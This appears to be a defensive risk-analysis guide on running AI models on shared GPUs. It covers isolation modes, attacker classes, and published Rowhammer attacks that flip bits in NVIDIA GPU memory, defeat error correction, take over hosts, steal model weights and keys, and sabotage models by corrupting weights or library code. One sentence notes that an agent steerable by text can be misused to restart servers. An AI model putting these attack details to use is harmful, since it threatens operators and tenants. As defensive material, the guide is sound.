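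NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which first appeared on the A100, divides the hardware itself. Each partition gets its own memory, cache and processors. vCluster, a company that sells software for dividing up clusters, puts the maximum at seven partitions per GPU and says each has its own memory controllers. MIG isolates tenants much better than the other two methods because their programs no longer compete for the same cache or memory. However, the partitions still share one package, one power supply and one connection to the server. The map should therefore record them as separate memory on the same device, since an attack through power use, for example, may work across partitions.

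A virtual GPU is a share of a physical GPU that a hypervisor presents to a virtual machine as if it were a separate device. The hypervisor may give each virtual machine a fixed amount of memory and let them take turns on the processors, or it may put each one on a MIG partition. The term covers both methods, so the analyst has to ask which is in use. Virtual machines have a clear advantage over containers because an attacker who takes over the driver in a virtual machine still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the rest of the server.

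Renting a whole machine removes co-tenants from the processors and memory, but previous tenants may have left code or data behind. Guo and Tomlinson point out that someone who rents a bare server may get enough access to plant code in the firmware that starts it, and that such code can survive replacement of the hard drive. If nobody clears a GPU's memory, it may still hold fragments of the last customer's work. An organisation that rents whole machines should ask what the cloud company checks and erases between customers. The machine also stays connected to a management network that the cloud company controls.

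Operators can test part of this themselves. Every NVIDIA GPU has a unique identifier, and the Kubernetes documentation shows that two containers sharing a GPU report the same one. The shop could compare the identifiers for its model and its output filter in a few minutes. It can't run the check inside another customer's container, so it has to rely on the provider to say whether they share a GPU.

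### Five attackers, defined by access

Motives are hard to establish, but the map shows what access each kind of person has. Five classes of attacker cover most cases:

- A remote user can send requests and read replies, and nothing more.
- A co-tenant can run code on the same physical hardware.
- A host administrator controls the hypervisor, the operating system or the management controller.
- A person with physical access can touch the machine.
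- A supplier makes, delivers or updates the hardware, the software or the model.

The table shows what each attacker could reach if the service does not use confidential computing, which runs code in memory that the hardware encrypts and isolates from the machine's operator.

| Attacker | Weights | Users' data | Keys | Library code | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote user | Can imitate the model from its replies | Through replies, filters or connected tools | Only if the model or its tools can read them | Only through a software flaw | Can send very costly requests |
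| Co-tenant | If isolation fails | If isolation fails, or from uncleared memory | If isolation fails | If isolation fails | Can slow shared hardware or crash a shared GPU |
| Host administrator | Can read and change | Can read and change | Can read most; a separate security chip may hold some | Can replace | Can switch the server off |
| Person with physical access | Can steal disks or probe memory connections | Same as for weights | Same as for weights | Can replace a disk or rewrite firmware | Can unplug the server |
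| Supplier | Through altered hardware, firmware or updates | Same as for weights | Same as for weights | Can alter before delivery or by update | Can supply parts or updates that fail |

The remote user's first entry refers to what Guo and Tomlinson call model distillation. The attacker sends the model many queries and trains a cheaper model on the answers. This copies much of the original's behaviour without accessing the weights file, and hardware defences don't prevent it.

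For a co-tenant, most of the work behind "if isolation fails" is estimating how likely that failure is. The estimate depends on the sharing mode, the type of memory and the attack, so three of the shop's assets may need three different estimates. The last column doesn't depend on isolation failing, because a program that crashes under MPS can accidentally take down other programs sharing the hardware.

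Suppliers are harder to place on the map because most never log in to the system. Guo and Tomlinson give a software example from December 2022, when attackers targeted PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, through a malicious dependency called torchtriton. They also warn that high demand has left the supply chain for AI hardware concentrated and poorly secured. A supplier's entry should list every product that arrives with privileged access, including firmware for network cards and disks.

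Attackers can move from one class to another. A remote user becomes a co-tenant when the service runs their code. Lin and colleagues went from co-tenant to host administrator when they took over a server from an ordinary GPU program. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, because agents act autonomously within the system. If an agent has permission to restart servers, anyone who can steer it with text can restart them too.

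It therefore helps to draw arrows between the rows of the table. An arrow from remote user to co-tenant means the service runs code on users' behalf, and one from co-tenant to host administrator means someone has demonstrated a takeover on similar hardware. If the arrows connect the remote user to the host administrator, the shop has to protect its weights and payment credential against anyone with an internet connection. Removing one arrow, such as by running users' code on separate machines, may reduce the risk more than strengthening the defences in every cell.

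### What published methods cover

Several published methods include lists of threats or assets, which save time and remind analysts of items they might overlook. They differ considerably in how far below the software they extend.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), mostly leaves out hardware. It acknowledges that AI systems face attacks on the platforms that run them, but places those attacks "within the scope of traditional cybersecurity taxonomies". For predictive models, it lists six things an attacker might control or use: training data, the model, test data, labels, source code and queries. Flipping bits in the weights would give an attacker control of the model, but the two routes it describes to that control are planting a hidden trigger and, where many participants train a model jointly, sending malicious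 updates.

That division of labour leaves a gap, because the traditional guidance for supercomputers has little on GPUs. The 2025 draft by Guo and colleagues builds on a general catalogue of security measures, or controls, and includes 288 of them. It adds advice to 60, one of which deals with shared accelerators. The advice there is to make sure that users' data is "cleared before being reassigned to the next user". This protects data left in memory, but doesn't stop another tenant from attacking while both are using the hardware. The draft also includes controls for firmware integrity, physical security and the supply chain, most of them taken from the general catalogue without extra advice. It says that a system with several tenants may need its own version of the guidance.

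Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May as NIST SP 800-234, which also tailors 60 controls. Analysts who cite it should use the final wording.

A team could apply both NIST documents correctly and still miss a Rowhammer attack on a model's weights, because the taxonomy leaves platforms to traditional security and the draft supercomputer guidance makes only one point about shared accelerators. The newer draft by Guo and Tomlinson partly closes this gap. It covers management controllers, start-up firmware, silent data corruption, uncleared GPU memory and Rowhammer on GPUs. However, it gives Rowhammer only one sentence and recommends no measures specifically against it. It also leaves the building, its power and cooling, and its staff to separate work. It is probably the best of these documents for a first list of hardware threats, though it doesn't include the likelihood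 of each threat.

*Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), follows a model through nine stages, from planning to monitoring. None of the four items in its stated scope concerns hardware or firmware. The guide is more useful for the first step of mapping the system, because its stages include data preparation and retraining, which an analyst who starts from a customer's request may overlook.

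MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is organised by attackers' aims and techniques. Once the system map is finished, an analyst can use ATLAS for ideas about how an attacker might get from one part to the next, but it doesn't show where those parts run. The analyst should check whether the current version covers accelerators and firmware before relying on it for either.

Zou, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Attacks on ML Systems* (2022) that risk frameworks designed for ordinary company networks no longer suit machine learning very well. They present their own framework as a first step, so it is better read as a case for new methods than as a checklist.

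Bitton and colleagues come closer to a working tool by extending MulVAL, an open-source program that builds attack graphs, which show how an attacker could combine weaknesses to reach a goal. The program applies rules to facts about a system. Under one rule, for example, an attacker can run code on a host if the host runs a network service, the service has a remotely exploitable flaw, and the attacker can reach the service over the network. If several rules lead to the same result, any one of them is enough.

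Their extension adds facts about machine learning, such as which host stores a model, which stores its training data and which runs each job. In their published examples the smallest location is a host, which they identify by its network address. Two models on the same GPU therefore look no different from two models on different GPUs in the same server. An analyst could add the missing level with a rule such as

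runs(A, G) and holds(G, M) and flippable(G) → may alter(A, M)

where A is an attacker, G a GPU and M a model. It says that an attacker who can run code on a GPU may be able to alter any model in its memory, if the memory's bits can be flipped. The rule errs on the side of caution, since a real attacker must also hit a bit that matters. Its value is that the program can then find routes nobody thought of, such as one that begins with a flaw in a stranger's container.

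Bitton and colleagues also asked eight experts which kinds of access are hardest for an attacker to get, and access to the deployed model file ranked hardest. The experts answered before researchers had read weights out of GPU memory from another user's process, so the ranking needs to be reassessed for shared GPUs.

### Mapping errors and how to spot them

Someone who has to judge a finished analysis rarely sees the servers, but mistakes in the map leave traces in the document.

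The most common mistake is probably to draw a single box marked "the cloud". This merges the hypervisor, the other customers, the staff and the management network into one party that the shop either trusts or doesn't. The resulting analysis leaves co-tenants off the list of attackers and assigns every hardware risk to the provider, often with a security certificate as the only evidence. A certificate may well be good evidence about the provider's staff and buildings, but it is weak evidence about whether two customers can share a GPU.

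Leaving out the management network is harder to notice, because customers' requests never cross it. Guo's (2024) slides on supercomputers show the computing zone using fast networks for jobs and data, and an ordinary network to reach the management zone. A map that follows only the data will miss the ordinary network. An analysis has left out the management controller if its list of everyone who can read the weights names only operating system accounts. A recovery plan that ends with reinstalling the operating system is another sign of this omission.

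Systems often run on their default settings, so an analyst may record a default without checking it. Kubernetes' *GPU allocation*, which describes one NVIDIA driver, gives a whole GPU as the default and says that an administrator has to switch on time-slicing or MPS. An analyst who reads this may write "dedicated GPU" even though a colleague has switched on time-slicing to save money. The settings file can also be misleading. If an administrator requests time-slicing on a MIG partition, Kubernetes accepts the setting without an error, but it has no effect on the hardware. A good analysis therefore records how and when somebody checked each entry, and treats an entry that cites only the provider's general documentation as an assumption.

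Some analyses treat two containers as separate machines even when they share hardware. Suppose the shop's model proposes a wrong refund once in 1,000 requests, and its filter misses one wrong refund in 100. If the two fail independently, a wrong refund gets through once in 100,000 requests. But if both run on the same GPU, and a fault there makes both fail once in 10,000 requests, the rate is about eleven times as high. A reviewer who sees two failure rates multiplied together should check that the map shows the components on separate hardware.

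The opposite mistake is to treat many machines as one. The draft supercomputer guidance says that where servers are identical, scanning one for vulnerabilities may be enough. That is reasonable for software, because identical copies have identical flaws. But memory chips of the same model differ in how easily their bits flip, so if a Rowhammer test fails to flip bits on one server in a fleet of 1,000, that is weak evidence about the other 999. A sign of this mistake is a single test result applied to a whole fleet, with no mention of how many machines were tested.

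Maps also go out of date. A cloud company may move a service to new GPUs, or a scheduler may start sending overflow to another region, without any change to the model. If only the cover of the analysis is dated, readers can't tell which entries still hold. The shop can reduce the problem by having its deployment software record the GPU's model, identifier and sharing mode each time the service starts, and by reopening the analysis when any of them changes.

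## Judging whether an attacker can flip bits in GPU memory

A system map shows who can run code on each GPU. Whether those people can also change someone else's data depends partly on the memory, because on some GPUs a program can flip bits it isn't allowed to write. In 2025 and 2026, researchers flipped bits this way on several NVIDIA cards, failed on others, and eventually succeeded on a card with error correction switched on. An analyst needs to know which cards and settings each result covers.

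### How reading memory can change it

GPU memory and a server's main memory are both DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and the rows are grouped into banks. To read any cell, the memory has to open, or activate, its whole row, and each bank can have only one row open at a time.

The charge in a memory cell leaks away, so the cell would lose its bit if it weren't recharged. The GPU's memory controller therefore refreshes every row, at least once every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6.

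Each activation also slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their cells leak charge faster. One activation does no harm, but if a program activates a row thousands of times before the next refresh, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose or gain enough charge to change its value. This effect is called Rowhammer. Page tables don't prevent it, because the attacker's program accesses only its own addresses.

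In *GDDRHammer* (2026), Hu, Brown and colleagues cite earlier measurements of how many row activations it takes to flip a first bit: about 139,000 in DDR3, an older kind of main memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in a low-power version of DDR4. On the GPU cards they tested, it typically took about 11,000. A GDDR6 bank can activate a row roughly every 47 nanoseconds, so 11,000 activations take about half a millisecond, which is far too fast for ordinary refresh to prevent the flip.

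Memory makers responded with target row refresh (TRR), in which the chip looks for rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can track only a limited number of rows, so an attacker can use decoy rows to hide the ones that cause flips. But decoys use up activations, and TRR still reduces the number of flips even when it can't prevent them all. Much of attackers' progress between 2025 and 2026 came from using fewer activations on decoys.

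Whether a cell flips also depends on the data in it and in nearby cells. Hu and colleagues found 379 flips on one card, and 347 of them turned a 0 into a 1. A memory test that writes only one pattern can therefore miss many weak cells.

### Why GPUs seemed harder to attack

Researchers first described Rowhammer in main memory in 2014, but nobody had studied it in GDDR6 or recent HBM until *GPUHammer* (2025), which attributes the delay to a lack of open testing tools. Another obstacle was that GPU makers don't publish how addresses correspond to physical rows, so an attacker doesn't know which rows are neighbours. A GPU also schedules its own threads, which number in the thousands, and this makes precise timing difficult. It merges repeated reads to save bandwidth, so a program that reads the same row ten times may activate it only once.

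The first results, from GPUHammer, were only eight flips in four banks of one card. Hu and colleagues say this led people to conclude that GDDR memory was highly resistant.

Most of these obstacles are things attackers don't yet know, so they protect a system only until somebody works them out and publishes them. Hu and colleagues released their code, and so did GPUBreach. A later attacker with the same kind of card can start from that code.

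### Three attacks on cards without error correction

Three attacks became public within two days in April 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). All three corrupt the GPU's page tables. The attacker flips a bit in one of his own program's page-table entries, so that the entry points to a page table instead of ordinary data. His program can then edit that table to gain access to any part of GPU memory.

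GDDRHammer tells us the most of the three about how common the weakness is. Hu and colleagues tested 17 RTX A6000 cards, a workstation model from NVIDIA's Ampere generation that some cloud companies also rent out, and flipped bits on 16 of them. They flipped no bits on the eight cards they tested from the next generation, Ada. Among the 16 vulnerable cards, the number of flips in a six-hour test ranged from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte, about a seventeenfold difference between cards of the same model.

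The team then read and wrote all of the server's main memory from an ordinary GPU program, which took 63 seconds on average.

The second attack, *GeForge* by Wan, Guo and colleagues, extended the problem to a common desktop card, the GeForce RTX 3060. It produced more than 1,100 bit flips on the card and needed only one of them to take over GPU memory. Both GeForge and GDDRHammer reach main memory only if the IOMMU is off. Schneier on Security describes this as the default in BIOS settings, which control how a computer starts, so it is common.

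GPUBreach, by Lin and colleagues, gets past the IOMMU by corrupting data the driver relies on. The team found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver accepts data from the GPU without checking it. This half of the attack, from GPU to server, doesn't depend on the GPU model. It worked with driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. It also worked on an L4 server card and a laptop RTX 3080, where the team couldn't flip any bits and simulated the flips instead. Anyone who later learns to flip bits on an L4 would therefore already have the rest of the attack.

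The same team used its access to GPU memory for theft and sabotage. It read a language model's weights and tried to steal secret keys from an encryption library that keeps each key in GPU memory for less than a millisecond. It recovered the full key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who watches 16 key exchanges has a better than even chance of getting at least one key.

For sabotage, the team changed a single branch instruction, which determines what a program does next, in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, which is what guessing among 1,000 categories would give. The models didn't crash, and their running time changed by less than 7 per cent. Checking the weights would not reveal the damage, because they were intact, but a regular test with known answers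 would reveal it immediately.

The attackers already had full write access to GPU memory when they changed the instruction, so they did not rely on one lucky bit flip. They had to search 5,436 branches in their own copy of the library to find the right one. Changing branches at random achieved nothing in 1,000 attempts.

### From 16 flips per gigabyte to 114,488

None of these three attacks works on a card with error correction on. That changed in August 2026, when Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, published a way to hammer the important rows much harder than the decoys. Their comparison of the five attacks on the RTX A6000 looks like this:

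| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | Compared with GPUHammer |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | 1 |
| GeForge | 18 | 1.1 times |
| GPUBreach | 45 | 2.8 times |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | 47 times |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | 7,155 times |

Each team used its own card, so the differences between the first three rows may reflect the cards as much as the methods. The increase from GPUHammer to GDDRHammer is better supported, because Hu and colleagues also ran the GPUHammer code on their own card and got 22 flips per gigabyte, compared with 758 using their method. GPUThor's figure is 28 times the highest that Hu and colleagues recorded on any of their 16 cards, so differences between cards are unlikely to explain the gap.

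GPUThor also reports results for three related cards. The RTX A4000 and A4500 each had more than 70,000 flips per gigabyte, and the A5000 had 377,552. For comparison, the paper cites up to 550,000 for a leading attack on DDR4 main memory.

The number of flips matters because an attacker can't use most of them. Hu and colleagues calculated that at least 4.7 per cent of flips would fall where their takeover could use them. At that rate, an attacker would expect less than one usable flip from GPUHammer's eight, and about 18 from the 379 that Hu and colleagues found in four banks. On an A6000 without error correction, GPUThor cut the total time for a takeover, including the search for a usable flip, from 21.9 hours to about one minute.

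### How two or three flips defeat error correction

The simplest code that can correct one flipped bit and detect two, as the ECC on these cards does, stores a single bit as four copies, so that only 0000 and 1111 are valid. Suppose the memory should hold 0000:

- After one flip it holds 0001. This is one step from 0000 and three from 1111, so the hardware restores 0000.
- After two flips it holds 0011, which is two steps from both valid patterns. The hardware can report an error but can't tell which pattern was right.
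- After three flips it holds 0111. This is only one step from 1111, so the hardware "repairs" it to 1111 and reports a successful correction.

Practical codes follow the same principle but use far less space. NVIDIA's takes up 6.25 per cent of memory. The company doesn't publish the details, but Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors in the GPUThor experiments that the code protects memory in 16-byte blocks. When three bits flipped in one block, the hardware flipped a fourth and counted the error as corrected.

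An attacker therefore needs several flips in the same 16-byte block. If flips fall at random, the expected number of blocks per gigabyte with two flips is about

F² / 2B

where F is the number of flips per gigabyte and B is the number of blocks in a gigabyte, about 67 million. GPUHammer's 16 flips give about two such blocks in a million gigabytes, which explains why error correction seemed sufficient in 2025. GPUThor's 114,488 flips give 98 blocks in every gigabyte. The team searched half a gigabyte of its A6000 with error correction off and found 53 blocks with two flips, close to the 49 that the formula predicts.

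Because the formula squares F, a 7,000-fold rise in flips produced a 50-million-fold rise in double flips. This reduced the protection from almost complete to partial without any change in the hardware, and better hammering would weaken it further.

Blocks with three flips are much rarer. The corresponding formula, F³ / 6B², gives about one such block per 18 gigabytes for the A6000, which has 48 gigabytes of memory. The team found one in half a gigabyte, so either it was lucky or flips cluster more than the formula assumes. The team also found two in a quarter of a gigabyte on the A5000, where the formula gives 0.5.

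Even double flips, which the hardware detects, can be enough for a takeover. The driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the affected program, during which the program can keep using the corrupted value. If that value is a page-table entry, the program has enough time to change something important in main memory.

### What GPUThor achieved with error correction on

With error correction on, Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of an A6000 and caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't repair, along with one silent corruption. Detected errors occurred about once per hour of hammering. Each one stops every program on the card until somebody resets the card, so a hostile tenant could keep a shared card out of service for part of every day. The GPU also replaces the affected row with a spare, and each bank has eight spares. One bank had its ninth error within 18 hours, and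 the card then flagged itself as defective.

The team also took over the server in two ways. The first used the silent triple flip, which doesn't stop the attacker's program, and worked with the IOMMU on. The second used double flips, and 26 of the 94 were in suitable places. This second attack has to finish within the 10 milliseconds, which is too short for the GPUBreach method of getting past the IOMMU, so it works only with the IOMMU off.

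These takeovers have limits that matter to a risk estimate:

- The team demonstrated them only on the A6000. It had rented the other three cards from a cloud company that didn't let customers switch error correction on.
- Finding suitable flips took about four days. The takeover itself then took less than two minutes.
- The attacker had the GPU to himself, which made the location of data in memory predictable. Other tenants' programs would probably make it harder to predict.
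- The method that works with the IOMMU on depended on a single triple flip.

How much a four-day search hinders an attacker depends on how long he has access to the same card. Weak cells are in different places on every card, so he must search the one he plans to attack. A tenant whose jobs move to a different server every day would probably never finish. A tenant who rents the same machine by the month has plenty of time, as does an employee with a workstation.

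GPUThor produced no flips on several other cards, including the A30 (HBM2 memory), the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X), and newer GDDR6 cards such as the L4 and L40. It also produced none on the A10 and the laptop RTX 3080, although other GDDR6 cards from the same Ampere generation were vulnerable. The paper's discussion section describes every Ampere GDDR6 card tested as vulnerable, but its appendix lists these two as having no flips.

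These negative results are encouraging, but they are much weaker evidence than the positive ones. The team tested only one gigabyte on each of these cards, using patterns it had developed for the A4000 to A6000. It suggests that the other cards may have a different form of TRR, which more sophisticated hammering might defeat, or may not be vulnerable at all. Reported flips on the A6000 rose from 16 per gigabyte to 114,488 in about a year. An analyst can reasonably judge bit flips to be much less likely on an HBM card than on an A6000, but not impossible.

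### Mistakes in press reports

Many analysts will first read about these attacks in the press, which omits some of their limits. With error correction on, the team opened a root shell, which gives full control of the host, only on the A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says they did so on all four cards. The team also recorded 387 double flips and two triple flips across the four cards with error correction off, but both that article and TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) attribute these flips to tests with it on. With error correction on, the team recorded 94 detected errors and one silent corruption on the A6000.

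Both articles also give the rate of forced resets as one every two hours. This figure probably comes from an earlier count of 11 detected errors in one bank over a day, reported in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). The later count covers four banks and gives about one an hour. The Hacker News correctly describes the takeover as limited to the A6000.

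The Next Web adds that the researchers found no flips on GDDR7, but the cards they list don't include one with GDDR7. It also discusses whether the takeover might work on the A100, a widely used server GPU. According to the paper, a triple flip would get past the A100's error correction because it is of the same type, but nobody in these studies has flipped a bit on an A100.

GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060, though some coverage credits GPUHammer with that number. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* attributes it correctly but describes GeForge as working "even when" the IOMMU is disabled. The attack requires the IOMMU to be disabled, because enabling it stops GeForge from reaching main memory. The article's wording could lead a reader to conclude that enabling it is pointless.

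### What NVIDIA recommends

NVIDIA published its first notice about Rowhammer on GPUs on 9 July 2025, according to IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. NVIDIA was responding to GPUHammer and recommended switching on error correction. Some newer cards have a second form of correction inside the memory chips, and TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* explains that Hopper and Blackwell cards that support it use it automatically. On older cards, somebody has to check whether error correction is switched on.

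Turning on error correction was good advice against the attacks of the time, but not every operator followed it. On GDDR6 cards, error correction reduces usable memory by 6.25 per cent, or 3 gigabytes on an A6000, and can slow programs by up to 10 per cent. In the GPUBreach study, Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default.

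The GPUThor team told NVIDIA about its attack on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA issued a second notice on 21 August. According to OSG's summary, NVIDIA recommends combining error correction, an IOMMU, data-centre products where more assurance is needed, monitoring of memory errors, and a review of who shares each GPU. It warns operators not to rely on error correction alone, and a driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem. NVIDIA's advice changed substantially in 13 months, so an analysis that cites only the 2025 notice is out of date.

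NVIDIA also advises that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated takeover. This is true of the double-flip method but too optimistic about the triple-flip method, which GPUThor used to take over the server with the IOMMU on. The triple-flip method relied on the driver using data from the GPU without checking it, so a driver that checks such data could block this route to the server. It wouldn't stop the flips or protect other users' data in GPU memory. An operator should ask NVIDIA which driver version, if any, makes those checks.

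It is less clear whether an attacker can flip bits in the memory of AMD cards. None of the five attacks targeted one, so the right entry in an inventory is "untested". AMD's security bulletin *GPUHammer* (2025), which predates GPUThor, lists the Radeon cards that AMD says support GDDR6 and recommends error correction as a protection.

### Stronger defences

Operators can't add the most thorough defences to cards they already own, but they can ask for them when they buy new ones.

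Refresh management counts the activations in each bank. When the count reaches a limit, the memory controller must pause so the chip can refresh rows at risk. The standards for GDDR6, HBM3 and DDR5 all include this feature, but hardware may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that the memory controllers of processors with DDR5 don't. Some GDDR6X cards apparently do, which may be one reason why GPUThor failed on the one GDDR6X card it tested.

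TRR fails because it can track only a few rows at once, so decoys can crowd out the real aggressor row. Per-row activation counting keeps a separate count for every row, so decoys no longer help the attacker. It is still unknown how much this would slow a GPU or how much storage it would need.

Stronger codes, such as Chipkill, can repair several wrong bits. They need more storage and bandwidth than the present code, and an attacker who can flip enough bits might still defeat them. Another approach is to store a cryptographic check value with each page table. The hardware could then detect any number of flipped bits, but it would have to stop the program instead of repairing the data.

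NVIDIA could also make attacks harder through software. Lin and colleagues suggest that the driver store page tables where no user's rows are next to them. This would protect the page tables but not another customer's weights.

### Reaching a judgement

In all of these results, researchers attacked machines they owned or rented. The results show what is possible and roughly how long it takes, but not how often criminals try. An analyst can therefore be fairly precise about whether an attack would work on a given machine, but must be much vaguer about whether anyone will attempt it. That depends partly on whether attack code is available. GPUThor's code was due for release on 15 November 2026, so an analyst should now assume that attackers have it.

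Suppose the shop runs its refund model on rented A6000 cards that it shares with other tenants. If error correction is off, any of those tenants could use published methods to take over the card in minutes, and probably the server too. The analyst should assume that another tenant can reach the model's weights, customers' messages and the payment credential. If error correction and the IOMMU are both on, the attacker needs days on the same card and a rare triple flip. The risk is then much lower, but the shop should still keep the payment credential on a different machine because it can be used to issue refunds.

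If an organisation does not share its H100 cards or run other people's code, an attacker would first have to get code onto the machine, for example through a malicious software package, and then flip bits in a type of memory that no published GPU attack has succeeded against. The analyst can rate this attack as unlikely and spend the time on other risks.

A change to one setting can turn the second case into the first, so the analysis should record all five of these items for every type of server:

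1. Memory type. Record the exact GPU model and take its memory type from the maker's data sheet, because the research papers don't always agree. Hu and colleagues list their Ada cards as GDDR6X, for example, while the GPUThor paper appears to count that family as GDDR6. Treat the RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 as vulnerable, other GDDR6 cards as uncertain, and HBM and GDDR6X cards as having no demonstrated flips so far.

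2. Error correction. Check on the running server that it is on, and record who can switch it off. If a cloud company doesn't let customers see or change the setting, get a written answer. On an A6000, "on" means that an attack takes days instead of about a minute.

3. IOMMU. Check that it is on and actually restricting the GPU, since many systems leave it off by default. Record the driver version beside it, because GPUBreach got past the IOMMU through the driver.

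4. Sharing mode. List everyone who can run code on the GPU, including users whose code the service runs for them. The GPUBreach attack works whether or not Multi-Process Service is on, so that service is no defence. Nobody has established whether MIG partitions would stop it. Virtual GPUs that take turns on one card do block GPUBreach, because they lack a memory feature it needs, but GDDRHammer apparently doesn't need that feature.

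5. Error counters. Collect corrected errors, uncorrectable errors, unexpected resets and row replacements for each card, and compare them with other cards of the same model. Set the alarm for a sudden rise, not a high total, because the GPUThor team found that the corrected-error counter largely stops counting after a few thousand. A quiet log is only weak reassurance: a triple flip triggers no row replacement, and the counter records it as one more successful correction.

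## Judging what flipped bits do to a model's behaviour

Most flipped bits in a model's weights have no noticeable effect, but a few ruin the model. The outcome depends mainly on the model's number format and on which bit of a number flips, so an analyst who knows only how many bits flipped can say very little about the harm.

### One weight in several formats

Models usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which have a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a fraction that adds detail. The value is

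±2^(e − b) × (1 + fraction)

where e is the stored exponent and b is a fixed offset, 127 in the 32-bit format and 15 in the standard 16-bit format.

A weight of 2⁻⁶, or 0.015625, has a stored exponent of 121 in the 32-bit format, which is 01111001 in binary. If the first of those bits flips, the exponent becomes 249 and the weight becomes 2¹²², about 5 followed by 36 zeros. The 16-bit format has only five exponent bits, so the same weight has a stored exponent of 9, or 01001. Flipping the first bit gives 25, and the weight becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

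Other bits do much less:

| Format | Flipped bit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Top exponent bit | 0.015625 | 5.3 × 10³⁶ |
| 16-bit floating point | Top exponent bit | 0.015625 | 1,024 |
| 16-bit floating point | Lowest exponent bit | 0.015625 | 0.0078125 |
| 16-bit floating point | Lowest fraction bit | 0.015625 | 0.01564 |
| 8-bit integer | Sign bit | 3 | −125 |
| 8-bit integer | Lowest bit | 3 | 2 |

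The number of flipped bits is a poor guide to their effect. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs of 1, each multiplied by a weight of 2⁻⁶, for a total of 15.63. Flipping the lowest fraction bit in all 1,000 weights changes each weight by about 0.1 per cent and raises the total to 15.64. If the top exponent bit flips in just one weight instead, the total rises to about 1,040.

An inventory entry that says only "16-bit" is ambiguous. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits. The same flip in bfloat16 produces 2¹²², as it does in the 32-bit format.

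The direction of the flip matters too. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that in bfloat16, changing exponent bit j (counting from 0 at the low end) from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ, and changing it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. The top exponent bit is 0 in any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, as nearly all are, so the dangerous flips are those from 0 to 1. Most of the flips that Hu and colleagues recorded were from 0 to 1.

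Integer formats limit the damage a flipped bit can do. Operators often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers that share a scale factor. With a scale of 0.005, a stored 3 stands for a weight of 0.015. Flipping the sign bit changes the 3 to −125, which stands for −0.625. That is a large error, but no flip in the integer can produce a weight larger in magnitude than 128 times the scale. But the scale factor is usually a floating-point number, and a flip in its top exponent bit corrupts every weight that shares it.

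### From 80 per cent accuracy to 0.1

Before anyone could attack the top exponent bit on a GPU, researchers knew that flipping it could damage a model's accuracy. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) simulated such flips and, according to *GPUHammer*, found that a single one could reduce accuracy by up to 99 per cent and that almost half of the weights were vulnerable.

GPUHammer (2025) reports an attack that used real bit flips against five well-known image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. The attacker and the victim took turns using an RTX A6000 with error correction off, and the attacker had only an ordinary user's rights. The attack needed the victim's weights to land on a weak memory cell. The attacker arranged this by exploiting a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, so a manager that delays or randomises reuse would make the attack harder.

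The team tried four weak cells, all of which flip from 0 to 1. For each cell and model it made 50 attempts, moving the weights each time so that the flip hit a different one, and reported the worst result. Two of the cells give this comparison:

| Model | Accuracy before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in the lowest fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
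| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

After the flip in the top exponent bit, all five models did no better than guessing.

The attacker could choose which weight to hit but not which bit of it. A weak cell has a fixed place in memory, and 16-bit weights start at every second byte, so each cell always corrupts the same bit of whichever weight is stored there. Two of the four cells lined up with fraction bits and two with the top exponent bit, which made the flips dangerous to 16-bit models. None lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, and 32-bit models on the same card lost little accuracy. The team expects that a longer search would find cells that line up with that bit.

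The table shows the worst of 50 attempts, so it overstates what an accidental flip would do. One bit in 16 is a top exponent bit, so if about half the weights are vulnerable, roughly one random flip in 32 would do serious damage. An attacker, however, can keep trying. With a cell in the right position, the models had lost over 99 per cent of their accuracy on average by the eighth attempt, and all 50 attempts took about half an hour.

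The team saw no flips on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080, though error correction inside the A100's memory chips may have hidden single flips. GPUHammer argues that Multi-Instance GPU would block the attack because it keeps different tenants' data in separate memory banks, but the team didn't test this.

### Backdoors that leave accuracy intact

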